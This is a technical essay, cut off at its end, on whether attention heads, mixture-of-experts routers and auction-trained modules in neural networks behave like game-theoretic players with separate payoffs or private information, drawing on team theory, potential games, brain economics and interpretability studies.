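$$C_i = \pi_i L + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta_i\rVert^2.$$

Here $L$ is the model's average prediction loss and $\pi_i$ is the head's share of responsibility for it. The shares add up to one. The second term penalises large weights, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

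Each head's objective includes a share of the loss $L$, but only its own weight penalty. Suppose there are two heads with equal shares, and a change to head 1 would lower $L$ by 1 while raising its weight penalty by 0.6. Head 1's objective would worsen by 0.1, because its share of the reduction in $L$ is only 0.5, although the two heads' combined objective would improve by 0.4. Economists call the benefit to head 2 an externality, because it falls on a player other than the one that changed.

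Chakrabarti and Balachundar show that the heads' choices nevertheless all follow from a single function, called a potential:

$$\Phi = L + \frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_j \frac{\lVert\theta_j\rVert^2}{\pi_j}.$$

Whenever a head changes its own weights, its private cost changes by exactly $\pi_i$ times the change in Φ, which makes the game a "weighted potential game". In the example, one part of Φ would fall by 1 and another would rise by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, so Φ would rise by 0.2, consistent with head 1's decision. If Φ is smooth enough, gradient descent on it approaches points where no head can lower its private cost by slightly changing its own weights.

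Their main interest is in costs that appear in no head's payoff. Two heads that compute the same thing waste capacity, and if their errors are correlated, the errors add up instead of cancelling out. Chakrabarti and Balachundar suggest that this is one source of hallucination, in which a model states something false as though it were true. They therefore define a social cost that adds two terms to $L$:

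$$C^\star = L + \beta_R\,\mathrm{TC}(Z_{1:H} \mid X) + \beta_C \sum_i I(Z_i; X).$$

$Z_i$ is the output of head $i$ and $X$ is the input. TC, the total correlation, measures how much the heads' outputs overlap given the input, and $I(Z_i; X)$ measures how much information each head carries about the input.

The price of anarchy is the social cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest achievable social cost. It is 1 if every equilibrium achieves that lowest cost. In the two-neuron chain, with the loss as the social cost, the price of anarchy is infinite because the worst equilibrium has a loss of 1 and the best outcome has a loss of 0.

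To bound this ratio, Chakrabarti and Balachundar measure how strongly each pair of heads interacts. They multiply the cosine similarity of the two heads' output matrices, $\omega_{ij}$, by the cosine similarity of the gradients that reach the heads, $\rho_{ij}$:

$$G_{ij} = \omega_{ij}\,\rho_{ij}, \qquad \Gamma = \Big(\sum_{i \ne j} G_{ij}^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

If two heads' output matrices have a similarity of 0.5 and their gradients a similarity of 0.4, their entry in the interaction matrix is 0.2. The theorem then states that

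$$\text{price of anarchy} \le \frac{1 + \beta_R + \beta_C}{1 - (K/\alpha)\,\Gamma^2},$$

where $K$ limits how quickly the gradient of the loss can change, and the bound applies only if the denominator is positive. For example, if both β's are 0.1 and $(K/\alpha)\Gamma^2$ is 0.2, an equilibrium costs at most 1.2/0.8 = 1.5 times the optimum. Weaker interaction between heads gives a tighter bound.

The theorem covers a modified game in which heads are also penalised for redundancy and for the information they carry, so it does not bound the inefficiency of ordinary training. The proof also assumes that the effect of one head's weights on another head's gradient is at most proportional to $G_{ij}$, which can fail. Suppose one head writes a bit $a$ along one direction, another writes a bit $b$ at right angles to it, and a later MLP layer computes their exclusive-or. The output matrices have a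 similarity of zero, so $G_{ij}$ is zero, but whether a larger $a$ raises or lowers the loss depends entirely on $b$.

### What the experiments on heads found

Chakrabarti and Balachundar tested the idea by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-0.5B, a 24-layer model with about half a billion weights, on 20 million tokens. They added two penalties to the usual loss at layer 19. One, a log-determinant term, penalizes excessive similarity between the heads in the interaction matrix. The other penalizes correlations between different features of different heads.

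Scores on six hallucination measures improved by about 8 percent on average over ordinary fine-tuning, against 4.5 percent for the next best method in the comparison. The largest gain was on a question-answering test, where the score rose from 0.376 to 0.445. Knowledge scores fell by 0.1 percent on average. With only the correlation penalty, hallucination scores improved by 5.1 percent and knowledge scores fell by 1.2 percent. With only the log-determinant penalty, hallucination scores improved by 1.7 percent and knowledge scores by 4.9 percent. In a preliminary run on a model with 3 billion weights, the score on the same question-answering test rose from 0.378 to 0.429, while two knowledge scores fell by about 2 percent.

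Chakrabarti and Balachundar also fitted a curve of the form the theory predicts to the relation between Γ and hallucination during training. It explained about half the variation (R² = 0.53). They call Γ a causal predictor, but the fit doesn't show that the change in Γ caused the improvement, because the penalties change many things about the heads at once.

Interaction between heads in the same "coalition" rose by 0.010 on average, and interaction between heads in different coalitions hardly changed. However, the researchers identified the coalitions by clustering the final interaction matrix, which favours pairs whose interaction had risen. The result is therefore weaker evidence of alliances than it appears.

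None of these results depends on heads being players. The experiment added two terms to the training loss, and they had useful effects. Game theory did influence one design choice, which was to apply the correlation penalty most heavily to weakly interacting pairs of heads, potential free-riders in game-theoretic terms. Reversing this made hallucination scores 2.1 percent worse. But Chakrabarti and Balachundar also offer a simpler explanation for the worse scores: penalising strongly interacting heads works against the gradient of the prediction loss.

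### Externalities without private information

Replacing each head's private cost with the potential Φ would not change any head's choices. Up to a constant factor, Φ is the head's own cost plus the other heads' weight penalties, which the head cannot affect. The heads are therefore strategically equivalent to a team. The inefficiency that Chakrabarti and Balachundar describe arises because Φ leaves out redundancy, and they address it by changing what training minimises.

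Their game also has no information sets (the term used in game trees for the cells of a player's partition). The heads choose weights, and the text enters the payoffs only as an average over many inputs. The heads observe nothing before choosing, so none can have information that another lacks.

One could add private information to Chakrabarti and Balachundar's model. A head's weights amount to a rule for responding to its input, and game theorists often let players choose such rules before any information arrives. If the heads had different read-outs, they would then have private information. But with payoffs equivalent to a common one, they would still have no reason to mislead one another. The model therefore shows how parts of a network could lower each other's payoffs, but not that one part has information that another lacks.

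### Economic models of the brain

Some economists assume private information inside a single mind. Brocas and Carrillo (2008), in *The Brain as a Hierarchical Organization*, model the brain as two systems, one of which has information the other lacks. The systems may also differ in how far ahead they look or how strongly they respond to temptation.

When the systems differ in information and in how far ahead they look, the uninformed system does best to link consumption to labour in every period, so that a person who consumes more must also work more. A short-sighted system that alone knows how valuable consumption is today has reason to exaggerate that value. Requiring more work in return discourages exaggeration, a logic familiar from contracts between people. When the conflict is about temptation, the best rule is a cap on consumption.

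In *Resource Allocation in the Brain*, Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo (2014) apply the same approach to a person doing several tasks at once. In their model, different brain systems handle different tasks and share a limited supply of processing resources. Each system's payoff depends only on its own task. A coordinator, which they associate with parts of the prefrontal cortex, tries to maximise total performance but lacks information about how much each system needs.

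They attribute this lack of information to anatomy. Neurons in one system typically detect a stimulus before neurons elsewhere, so for a time only part of the brain has the information. The brain then transmits it along only some pathways. Some areas are connected in only one direction or not at all, because neural connections use a lot of energy and evolution has kept them scarce. Depth, position and routing place very similar limits on a transformer.

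The full model has three tasks, including a simple movement whose needs the coordinator knows. If that task hardly matters, the problem reduces to dividing a fixed budget $k$ between two systems with unknown needs $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. The best rule gives each system a guaranteed amount, $k_1$ or $k_2$, and lets it exceed this only if the other leaves some of its guarantee unused. If both systems report their needs truthfully, system 1 receives

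$$x_1 = \min\{\theta_1,\ \max(k_1,\, k - \theta_2)\},$$

and the rule for system 2 is the same with the subscripts exchanged.

Suppose the budget is 10, each system's need is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and the tasks are equally important. Each system's guarantee is then 5. The table compares this rule with what a fully informed coordinator would do if the loss on each task were the square of the shortage.

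| Needs | Capped allocation | Total loss | Fully informed allocation | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 3 and 4 | 0 | 3 and 4 | 0 |
| 3 and 9 | 3 and 7 | 4 | 2 and 8 | 2 |
| 6 and 9 | 5 and 5 | 17 | 3.5 and 6.5 | 12.5 |

The caps give up some performance in exchange for honest requests. Suppose the coordinator instead divided the budget in proportion to the requests. With needs of 6 and 9, system 1 would get 4 units if both systems asked truthfully, but it could get 5 by asking for 9. Under the capped rule, a system's limit depends on the other system's request, not its own. System 1 gets 5 units whether it asks for 6 or 9, so it gains nothing by exaggerating.

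The guarantees depend on how much each task matters. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the importance of the tasks and needs range evenly from 0 up to $\bar\theta_1$ and $\bar\theta_2$, the guarantees satisfy

$$a_1(\bar\theta_1 - k_1) = a_2(\bar\theta_2 - k_2), \qquad k_1 + k_2 = k.$$

In the example, making task 1 twice as important would raise its guarantee from 5 to about 6.7 and lower the other task's to about 3.3.

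The systems don't have to send literal messages. Alonso and colleagues show that the coordinator can supply resources at a steady rate and redirect them when a system stops using them. If the budget of 10 arrives over ten seconds and each system receives half a unit per second, a system that needs 3 stops after six seconds. The remaining 4 units go to the other system, which ends up with 7, as in the table. Neither system needs any information about the other.

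The model fits some experimental findings. When a demanding task becomes easy and an easy one becomes demanding, brain activity lingers in the system that used to be busy, and people do worse at the newly demanding task. The model explains this by having the coordinator estimate each system's present needs from its past ones. A coordinator that could observe those needs directly would have no reason to rely on the past. This support is indirect, since other kinds of delay could produce the same pattern.

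Alonso and colleagues recognise that many economists doubt that parts of one brain would have competing goals. They reply that some neuroscience theories describe groups of neurons as competing for stimulation and reward. Cooperation, they add, would require more connections, because each system would have to report its needs or weigh them against those of the other systems. They conclude only that competition is a plausible alternative to treating the brain as a team.

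The router in a layer of experts is the closest thing in a transformer to their coordinator, but its situation is almost the reverse. The router receives the whole stream vector, while an unselected expert receives no input from which to compute a request. The router may choose badly because it has no information about how useful an expert's output would be, but the expert doesn't have this information either. An economic model of the brain therefore cannot simply carry over to transformers, even if its assumptions about the brain are right.

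### Load-balancing losses

Diverging payoffs are more likely to be found in mixture-of-experts models, where designers want two different things from the router. Better predictions may require sending many tokens to the same expert, but efficient use of hardware requires spreading them out. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a balancing term weighted too heavily interferes directly with the language-modelling gradient.

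*Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) gives a common form of the combined loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, n \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i P_i.$$

Here $n$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the fraction of selected tokens that go to expert $i$, $P_i$ is the average probability the router gives that expert, and λ sets the weight of the balancing term. With four equally used experts, the balancing term before multiplication by λ is 4 × 4 × (¼ × ¼) = 1. If one expert receives all the tokens and all the probability, the term is 4.

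The two goals conflict, but both are part of the same total loss. No expert gains from receiving more tokens, and the router and experts don't have separate rewards for balance and accuracy. The two goals do affect the components unevenly, however. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) points out that each layer's router matrix is mainly responsible for balance in that layer, and that it is unclear whether attention and expert weights should receive gradients from the balancing term as large as those from the prediction loss.

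Some developers have removed balancing from the loss. *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Han and Zhong, 2025) analyses a method that the AI company DeepSeek developed and used to train its V3 and V4 models. Each expert has a bias, which the router adds to that expert's score when choosing experts. After every batch of text, the training program lowers the bias by a small step, such as 0.001, for experts that received too many tokens and raises it for those that received too few. The gradient calculation treats the biases as constants.

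Han and Zhong show that the biases work much like prices in a problem of assigning tokens to experts, since crowding makes an expert less likely to be chosen. An earlier method used a shortened auction for the same purpose. Under DeepSeek's method, different parts of the model adjust towards different targets, because the bias updates respond to load while gradient descent trains the other weights to reduce the loss. If sending more tokens to expert 3 would improve predictions, gradient descent can raise its score while the bias update lowers its bias.

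Even so, no component can gain from private information here. The training program counts the tokens itself, so no expert can misreport its load. The biases reflect each expert's load in earlier batches, which no component can read from the current text. But they change only through a fixed rule that doesn't depend on what any component communicates.

Mouzouni (2026), in *Three Phases of Expert Routing*, explicitly models routing as a game, but the players are tokens. Each token wants a high-quality expert and pays a cost for choosing a crowded one, like a driver choosing between a fast road and an empty one. With $q_i$ for the quality of expert $i$ and $\mu_i$ for its share of the tokens, the cost of choosing it is

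$$-q_i + \gamma\,\mu_i.$$

Mouzouni estimated the congestion coefficient γ at 20 points during the training of OLMoE, an openly published language model. The coefficient rose from about 14 to between 36 and 39, then fell to 8.5 by the end. Balance therefore seems to take priority early in training, while experts can specialise later. A less detailed series from another model, OpenMoE, also rose and then fell.

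The balancing term in OLMoE's loss accounts for only 0.64 of the final 8.5. According to Mouzouni, the router absorbed the rest into its own weights during training. But the game predicted the experts' loads only about as well as the ordinary softmax rule, which turns scores into probabilities (errors of 0.199 and 0.200, respectively). Mouzouni acknowledges this and values the game as a way to interpret how routing changes. The game does not assign payoffs to experts or give tokens different information about the crowd.

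### Modules with separate payoffs

Designers can give parts of a learning system conflicting payoffs. In a generative adversarial network, one of Balduzzi's examples, a "Forger" produces imitations of real data and a "Curator" is trained to distinguish the two. The Forger succeeds when the Curator fails. The Curator cannot observe where a sample came from, and training can change what the Forger produces. The example therefore meets all three conditions for an incentive to mislead. Whether this counts as deception between components depends on whether one regards the Forger and the Curator as one system or as two networks, each with its own loss.

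Components can also interact through auctions, which are less adversarial. In *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Chang, Kaushik and colleagues built systems in which each module can transform the current state of a problem in one particular way, such as rotating an image. At every step, the modules bid for the right to act. The winner pays for the state it receives and sells the state it produces to the next winner. Similar designs go back to John Holland's "bucket brigade" of 1985. Chang and colleagues contrast these modules with the weights in an ordinary network, which do not each have a separate problem to solve.

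In their main theoretical design, the winner's payoff at step $t$ is

$$U_t = r_t + \delta\,b^{\max}_{t+1} - b^{\text{second}}_t,$$

where $r_t$ is any immediate reward, $b^{\max}_{t+1}$ is the highest bid at the next step, δ discounts later income, and the price is the second-highest bid at the present step. Losers get nothing.

Under this pricing rule, which economists call a Vickrey auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid. A module therefore can't do better than to bid what a state is worth to it. Suppose a state is worth 0.8 to one module and the strongest rival bids 0.6. If the module bids 0.8, it wins and gains 0.2. Bidding 0.7 would bring the same gain, and bidding 0.5 would lose the auction. If the rival bids 0.9 instead, the module could win only by bidding more than 0.9, and would then lose 0.1.

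When modules must learn what states are worth, the system can still settle into a bad equilibrium. Chang and colleagues give an example in which one module values a state at 1 and bids 100, while another values it at 2 and bids 0. The first module wins and pays nothing. The second could win only by paying 100, so neither can gain by changing its bid. To address this, they add a copy of every module. Competition between copies pushes bids towards true values and makes each winner's payment match what the previous winner receives.

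Their experiments include a clear case of learned misreporting. In one task, the system had to move through a row of states to reach a reward of 0.8 at the end. When winners paid their own bids and modules had no copies to compete with, the modules learned to bid almost nothing, far below what the states were worth. A module could win at a lower price by understating its value. With copies, bids rose much closer to the true values. Parts of a trained system therefore responded to their own incentives as economic theory predicts.

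The design also worked on other tasks. In one, modules learned to rotate and shift distorted images of digits until a separate classifier could recognise them. They earned an average reward of 0.933 out of 1. In a navigation task, the system adapted faster than a conventionally trained one when the rewards for two goals were swapped.

These systems contain a modest amount of private information, since all the bidding networks receive the same description of the current state. Each module separately learns how much it can earn by acting, which corresponds to a bidder's private valuation. In one experiment, the researchers randomly excluded some modules from each round so that every module would sometimes win and learn its value. Language models are normally trained on a single prediction loss, with no market in which attention heads could buy or sell.

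### Selection for subagents

Training may also produce components with their own goals even though nobody designed them that way. The essay *Selection processes for subagents* suggests five ways this might happen. A "subagent" here is a part of a network that acts on a coherent set of preferences.

- Speed could favour parallel modules. An animal that does not yet know how strong a predator is might prepare to fight and to flee at the same time, then choose when it finds out.
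- Small circuits may be easier for training to find than one large circuit. Several modules with simple goals could then stand in for a single complicated goal.
- A system that has to predict groups of people might build internal models of them, and later use those models in its own decisions.
- If the goals in an environment change one at a time, separate modules for each goal may be easier to learn.
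- Internal criticism might improve performance, as it does when one network tries to find faults in another's work.

The essay presents these ideas as rough thoughts and reports no experiments. It also leaves open whether human brains contain subagents, so the brain is not a proven example.

Most of these arguments support specialisation more than conflict. The module that prepares an animal to fight and the one that prepares it to flee both succeed if the animal survives. They may have different information, but neither gains by misleading the other. Internal models are different, because a language model that predicts a negotiation may represent two people with opposed aims and different secrets. However, those people are not themselves components, and one component may hold information about both.

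The essay proposes testing the first idea by withholding a crucial fact from a network until its last layer. If the network had already prepared a separate plan for each possibility, its earlier layers should contain distinct modules. This would show that the modules exist and perhaps that they process different information. To show that their payoffs differ, an experimenter would also have to find a module that keeps pursuing its own goal even when this makes the whole network perform worse.

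## The view that components are parts of one trained function, not players

Chang and colleagues gave each module in their auctions its own income, and the modules' bids changed when the payment rules did. An attention head in an ordinary language model has no income, and it responds to a given input the same way while the model is in use. On the opposing view, such a component is one part of a single function that training has fitted to a single goal, so it is a mistake to call it a player.

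### Fixed responses during use

After training, an attention head cannot choose between outputs any more than a lamp wired to a sensor can, so it can have no incentive to mislead. This is the strongest objection to strategic models because it holds whatever the training objective was. Even the generator in a generative adversarial network, which is trained to fool the discriminator, only applies a fixed rule once training stops.

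The objection may seem to rule out people as players too. If human brains are deterministic, a person in a given state also has only one possible response, yet game theory applies to people. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) avoids this difficulty by defining agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently.

One of their examples is a mouse on an icy row of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and tries to go left or right, but a quarter of the time it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it tries to go left, the probability is 0.3. If an experimenter starts putting the cheese mostly on the left and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it will try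 to go left instead.

A thermostat does not adapt in this way. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. Engineers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They make the same distinction in reinforcement learning, where training rewards a system for the results of its actions. The training process is an agent, but the policy it produces generally isn't, because the policy stays the same when the effects of its actions change.

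A trained head fails the test too. Suppose a head writes a signal that makes "Anna" more likely as the next word, and an engineer edits the later layers so that the same signal makes "Anna" less likely. The head will still write the same signal. No evidence of the edit can reach the head at that position, because information does not flow from later layers to earlier ones. Further training would change the head or the layers that read from it, but in that case the training process adapts the network.

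The whole model is harder to classify, because a frozen model can sometimes change its behaviour when its input shows that an earlier action failed. That might make the model an agent by this definition without making any of its heads one.

### One loss for every weight

During training, components do have alternatives, because the training program can change their weights. What matters then is what the program selects for. Let $\theta_k$ be a single weight. One step of gradient descent changes it by $\Delta\theta_k = -\alpha\,\partial L/\partial\theta_k$, and the effect of all these changes on the loss is, to first order,

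$$\Delta L \approx \sum_k \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_k}\,\Delta\theta_k = -\alpha \sum_k \left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_k}\right)^2.$$

No term in the sum can be positive. Each weight moves in the direction that would lower $L$ if the other weights stayed fixed, and the formula has no term for benefit to the head that the weight belongs to. Suppose two heads write the same signal, and the loss would fall if head 1 wrote less of it. Gradient descent then shrinks head 1's output weights, even though this reduces head 1's influence on the prediction.

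Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiable Game Mechanics*, describe the general case, in which player $i$ controls the weights $w_i$ and has a loss $\ell_i$. The players all move at once, each against its own gradient:

$$\xi(w) = (\nabla_{w_1}\ell_1,\ \dots,\ \nabla_{w_n}\ell_n).$$

If every $\ell_i$ is the same $L$, this list is the gradient of $L$, and the players' moves together make one step of ordinary training. If the losses differ, the result can be quite unlike training on a single loss. For example, if player 1 controls $x$ and has the loss $xy$, and player 2 controls $y$ and has the loss $-xy$, their gradients are $y$ and $-x$. When both players descend these gradients in very small steps, the point $(x, y)$ circles the origin at a constant distance. Descent on a single function cannot do this, because the function's value would have to keep falling around the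 circle and still return to where it started.

The Jacobian of a game, a matrix that records how each player's gradient changes with everyone's weights, provides a test for this difference. In the circling example, raising $y$ by 1 raises player 1's gradient by 1, but raising $x$ by 1 lowers player 2's gradient by 1. With a shared loss, both effects would equal $\partial^2 L/\partial x\,\partial y$, making the Jacobian symmetric. Letcher and colleagues call a game with a symmetric Jacobian a potential game. The incentives in the multi-head attention game and under load-balancing losses also reduce to a single function. Treating components that all share one loss as players therefore predicts exactly the same course of training as treating them as parts of one function.

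### Different information with one payoff

Components that share a loss but have different information form a team. According to *Common Information Approach for Static Team Problems with Polish Spaces* (2023), Jacob Marschak introduced team decision theory, and Roy Radner established important results on how each member's best rule relates to the team's best rules. Radner (2018), in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, adds that team members also have common beliefs, and places the theory between individual decision theory and game theory.

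Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, sets out the model formally. Each member $i$ has a strategy $\beta_i$, which covers what to observe, what to tell the others and how to act. A single payoff function ω depends on all the strategies and on the state of the world $s$, and the team looks for

$$\beta^* = \arg\max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}_s\big[\,\omega(\beta_1, \dots, \beta_n;\, s)\,\big].$$

A network fits this form if $s$ is the input text, $\beta_i$ is the function that component $i$ computes, and ω is the negative of the loss. Groves observes that the standard team problem involves no incentive issues, because the members have no conflict of interest.

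Suppose component A receives a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and component B must name it. A can send B one bit, but the channel flips it one time in ten. The table shows how often B is right under different pairs of rules.

| | B names what it receives | B names the opposite | B always names 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sends the true bit | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| A sends the opposite | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
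| A always sends 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The best possible score is 0.9, and A can't improve it by misreporting. If A reverses the bit, the score drops to 0.1 unless B reverses it back, which only restores the 0.9. A better channel would raise the score. If A could send the bit three times and B went with the majority, B would be right with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972. If their payoffs were opposed, as in the coin game where Alice wanted Bob to guess wrong, the extra messages would be useless, and B would still be right only half the time.

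In the pair in the bottom right corner, A always sends 0, B always names 0, and neither can raise the score by changing only its own rule. Team theorists call such a pair person-by-person optimal. *On Team Decision Problems with Nonclassical Information Structures* (2021) notes that the best strategy for a team always has this property, but the example shows that a poor strategy can have it too. An observer who found that A's messages carried no information might suspect A of hiding the bit, although A and B have the same payoff and both would score higher if they communicated.

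Groves also describes a large firm whose independent units each keep their own profit, while a head office makes decisions based on what they report. In this case, a unit can gain by sending false information, even though the firm as a whole loses. The firm could pay every manager a share of total profit, which would turn the managers into a team but would not distinguish those who decided well from those who decided badly. It could instead pay only for correct decisions, but then the head office would need to know which decisions were correct. Gradient descent avoids this trade-off by adjusting every weight to improve the same overall objective. It can also calculate each weight's separate effect on that objective, because the training program has access to the whole network.

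When components share a loss, a difference in their information is therefore a problem of communication, not incentives. The problem can still be hard because members of a team cannot pool what they know, which limits the use of standard methods such as dynamic programming. One way to tackle it, the "designer's approach", is to choose every member's rule in advance from the point of view of a single planner. Training resembles this, since one program sets all the weights before the model is used.

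Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, built such a team. Each agent has its own view of the environment and a vector of its own, and at every step it receives the average of the other agents' vectors. With two agents and simple layers, one step is

$$\begin{pmatrix} h_1' \\ h_2' \end{pmatrix} = \sigma\!\left( \begin{pmatrix} H & C \\ C & H \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} h_1 \\ h_2 \end{pmatrix} \right),$$

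where $H$ acts on an agent's own vector, $C$ on the message from the other agent, and σ is a nonlinear function. This is also one layer of an ordinary neural network. Sukhbaatar and colleagues state that when agents cooperate fully, it makes no difference whether each has its own controller or all are pieces of one larger model. The agents learned what to send by gradient descent, and they performed better than agents that could not communicate.

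The equivalence holds only if every agent receives the same reward regardless of its contribution. The agents still have private information, because each starts with a view that the others lack. Someone can therefore call the parts of a network "agents" in this sense without claiming anything about their incentives.

### Choosing the units

The choice of unit affects both payoffs and information, and the obvious candidates often don't match what the network does. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split each weight matrix of a four-layer language model with 67 million weights into simple pieces, each of which reads along one direction and writes along another. The pieces had to add up to the original weights, and only a few could be necessary on any given text. To test whether the rest were unnecessary, the researchers removed them in the combinations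 most likely to damage the output.

One head in this model gave about 60 percent of its attention to the previous token, so researchers would normally label it a "previous-token head". Bushnaq and colleagues traced the behaviour to two pieces, one in the query weights and one in the key weights, which extend across several heads. When they removed the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had been attending to them. The same query piece also works with a different key piece to direct attention to earlier punctuation and line breaks, and the "previous-token head" takes part in this as well. Heads and functions in this model therefore do not match one to one. *Beyond Components* (2025) describes a head in another model that separated meanings, marked important entities and handled the start of a sequence.

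The boundaries of circuits depend on the method used to find them, so circuits may not be a better choice, even though researchers define them by what they do. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared the circuits for pairs of tasks. With one method, the two circuits shared between 11 and 31 percent of their combined components, and another method found more overlap. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), one method needed 1.5 to 5 times as many connections as another to reproduce a model's behaviour about equally well. The circuits do have a stable core, though. In one model with about a billion weights, every induction head was in the part shared by the circuits for different sets of inputs.

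A clear signal in the residual stream doesn't show that one particular component sent it. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) examined three kinds of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. All three relied on largely the same attention heads, and the kind with the most compact representation in the stream had no head dedicated to it. Heads also vary between training runs. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* found that middle-layer heads were the least alike across models trained from different random starting points, while the residual stream was comparatively stable. A list of players made for one run might therefore not fit another, even if both models make similar predictions.

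### Independent tasks, shared heads

In natural text, it is hard to tell whether an unintelligible attention head does several jobs, does part of one job or is the wrong unit to examine. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (ICML 2026) avoids this problem by using artificial data for which the right computation is known. Several independent hidden processes, called factors, jointly produce a sequence of tokens. To predict the next token, a transformer has to update a separate estimate for each factor.

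An earlier paper, *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), found that transformers store such factors in separate parts of the stream, at right angles to each other. These parts overlapped substantially before training. The separation appeared even in streams of up to 480 dimensions, far more than the factors needed. One might expect the attention heads to divide the work the same way, with one head or group of heads per factor.

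The ICML paper found that they need not. Some heads specialised in one factor, some combined with others to update a single factor, and some contributed to several. Which pattern emerged depended on the process that generated the data, the number of heads and the course of training. The reason is that each factor's update constrains only the heads' total contribution. For factor $n$, the total that position $i$ receives from position $j$ is

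$$\sum_h A^h_{ij}\, P_n\, W_O^h W_V^h\, x_j,$$

where $P_n$ keeps only the part of a vector that belongs to factor $n$. Suppose the right total is 0.6 times some vector. One head could supply all of it, two heads could supply 0.3 each, or one could supply 0.8 and the other −0.2. The paper proposes a measure called effective subspace attention, which combines the heads' attention patterns with their value and output matrices. It recovers the predicted computation even when the individual patterns look meaningless.

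This is a problem for any game that treats each head as a player. If payoffs depend on what each head contributes, the three ways of reaching 0.6 give the heads different payoffs, even though the networks make identical predictions. In the third case, the head that contributes −0.2 might even appear to be working against the others. However, the experiment used small, controlled tasks, and it doesn't rule out that some heads in language models are natural units.

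Players in other games have fuzzy boundaries too. Economists often treat a company as one player, although it consists of people with their own aims. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett and suggests treating a system as an agent at whatever level is useful for prediction. He says he has no satisfactory account of what makes a group a real agent. A comment on his essay gives an example in which whether something looks like an agent depends on the level. Two agents can each choose heads, tails or a coin flip, and both choose to flip. Each could be trying to be unpredictable to the other. But no goal for the pair makes two coin flips uniquely best, because some fixed pair of choices would always do at least as well.

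### Strategy without deliberation

Defenders of strategic models can reply that players don't need to deliberate, since evolutionary game theory applies to animals and even to genes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) traces it to the biologist Ronald Fisher's explanation of why many species have about as many males as females, even when most males never mate. If females outnumber males, a male has more grandchildren on average than a female, so a tendency to have sons spreads until the numbers are equal, without any animal having to work this out. Training could likewise produce components that behave strategically although each only follows a fixed rule.

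The analogy breaks down over what gets selected. In the standard Hawk-Dove game, two animals meet over a resource worth $V$. Two hawks fight, and the loser suffers an injury that costs $C$. A hawk takes everything from a dove, and two doves share. If $p$ is the fraction of hawks, evolution changes it according to the replicator equation

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p\,\frac{W_H - \bar W}{\bar W},$$

where $W_H$ is the average fitness of hawks and $\bar W$ that of the whole population. Hawks therefore spread whenever they do better than average, whatever this does to everyone else.

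Let $V = 2$ and $C = 4$. The population then settles at half hawks and half doves, with an average payoff of 0.5 per encounter. A population of only doves would average 1, but a few hawks could invade it. If a training program instead adjusted the share of hawks, $p$, to maximise the average payoff, which is $1 - 2p^2$, it would reduce the number of hawks to zero. Gradient descent on a shared loss is like this program, so it lacks the separate payoffs that produce conflict in the evolutionary game.

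Evolutionary game theory is also an odd source of support for private information. SIUE's *A very short intro to evolutionary game theory* explains that the theory does not use the notion of what a player knows, and that players need only have strategies, perhaps hardwired, that they pass on to their offspring.

A strategic description could still be useful if it predicted something new. The closest example is *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), which studied two ways for a transformer to solve the same task. The first used examples in the input, and the second relied more on associations stored in the weights. They competed and also helped each other during training. The first emerged quickly but later faded. A small mathematical model reproduced the fading and led to further experiments. When the researchers made the example in the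 input match the query exactly, the first strategy persisted.

The rivals in that study were strategies, though, and training evaluated both by the network's performance. To show that components are playing a game, defenders of the reply would need to identify something that makes a component grow or persist because of its own success, even when this raises the loss. Without that, they would at least need to show that a strategic model predicts behaviour that a model of one shared loss does not.

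### Local and noisy updates

Real training differs from the ideal of a single planner. The gradient predicts the effects of only small changes, and the training program estimates it from a small batch of text at each step. Suppose the network's output is $a + b$, its target is 1, and both weights start at 0. The loss, $(1 - a - b)^2$, starts at 1. With a step size of 0.6, gradient descent moves each weight to 1.2. Either change alone would cut the loss to 0.04, but together they raise it to 1.96. In deep networks, changes in successive layers multiply. blbadger points out in *Gradients are sensitive to minibatch composition* that a small increase in one layer can then cause a large change in another layer's activations.

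Components can therefore interfere with each other during training. But both weights in the example were moving to reduce the same loss, and a smaller step would have prevented the interference. Noise from small batches has no consistent direction that would favour one component over the others. Common training methods also rescale the step for each weight, which changes how fast the weight moves but does not give it a separate objective.

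Similarly, redundant heads need not be free-riders, even if they look like them. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) explains specialisation without separate payoffs. In its theoretical model, the heads begin unspecialised, and gradient descent then aligns different heads with different signals one after another. Many heads in real models remain redundant and learn similar representations.

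This reply succeeds only if the departures from the gradient are systematic. One could average the updates over many batches and check whether the Jacobian of the average is symmetric, as it would be if the updates followed the gradient of a single function. If it were not, one would also have to show that the part of the updates that does not follow a gradient consistently benefits particular components at the expense of the total.

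### Conflict on other data

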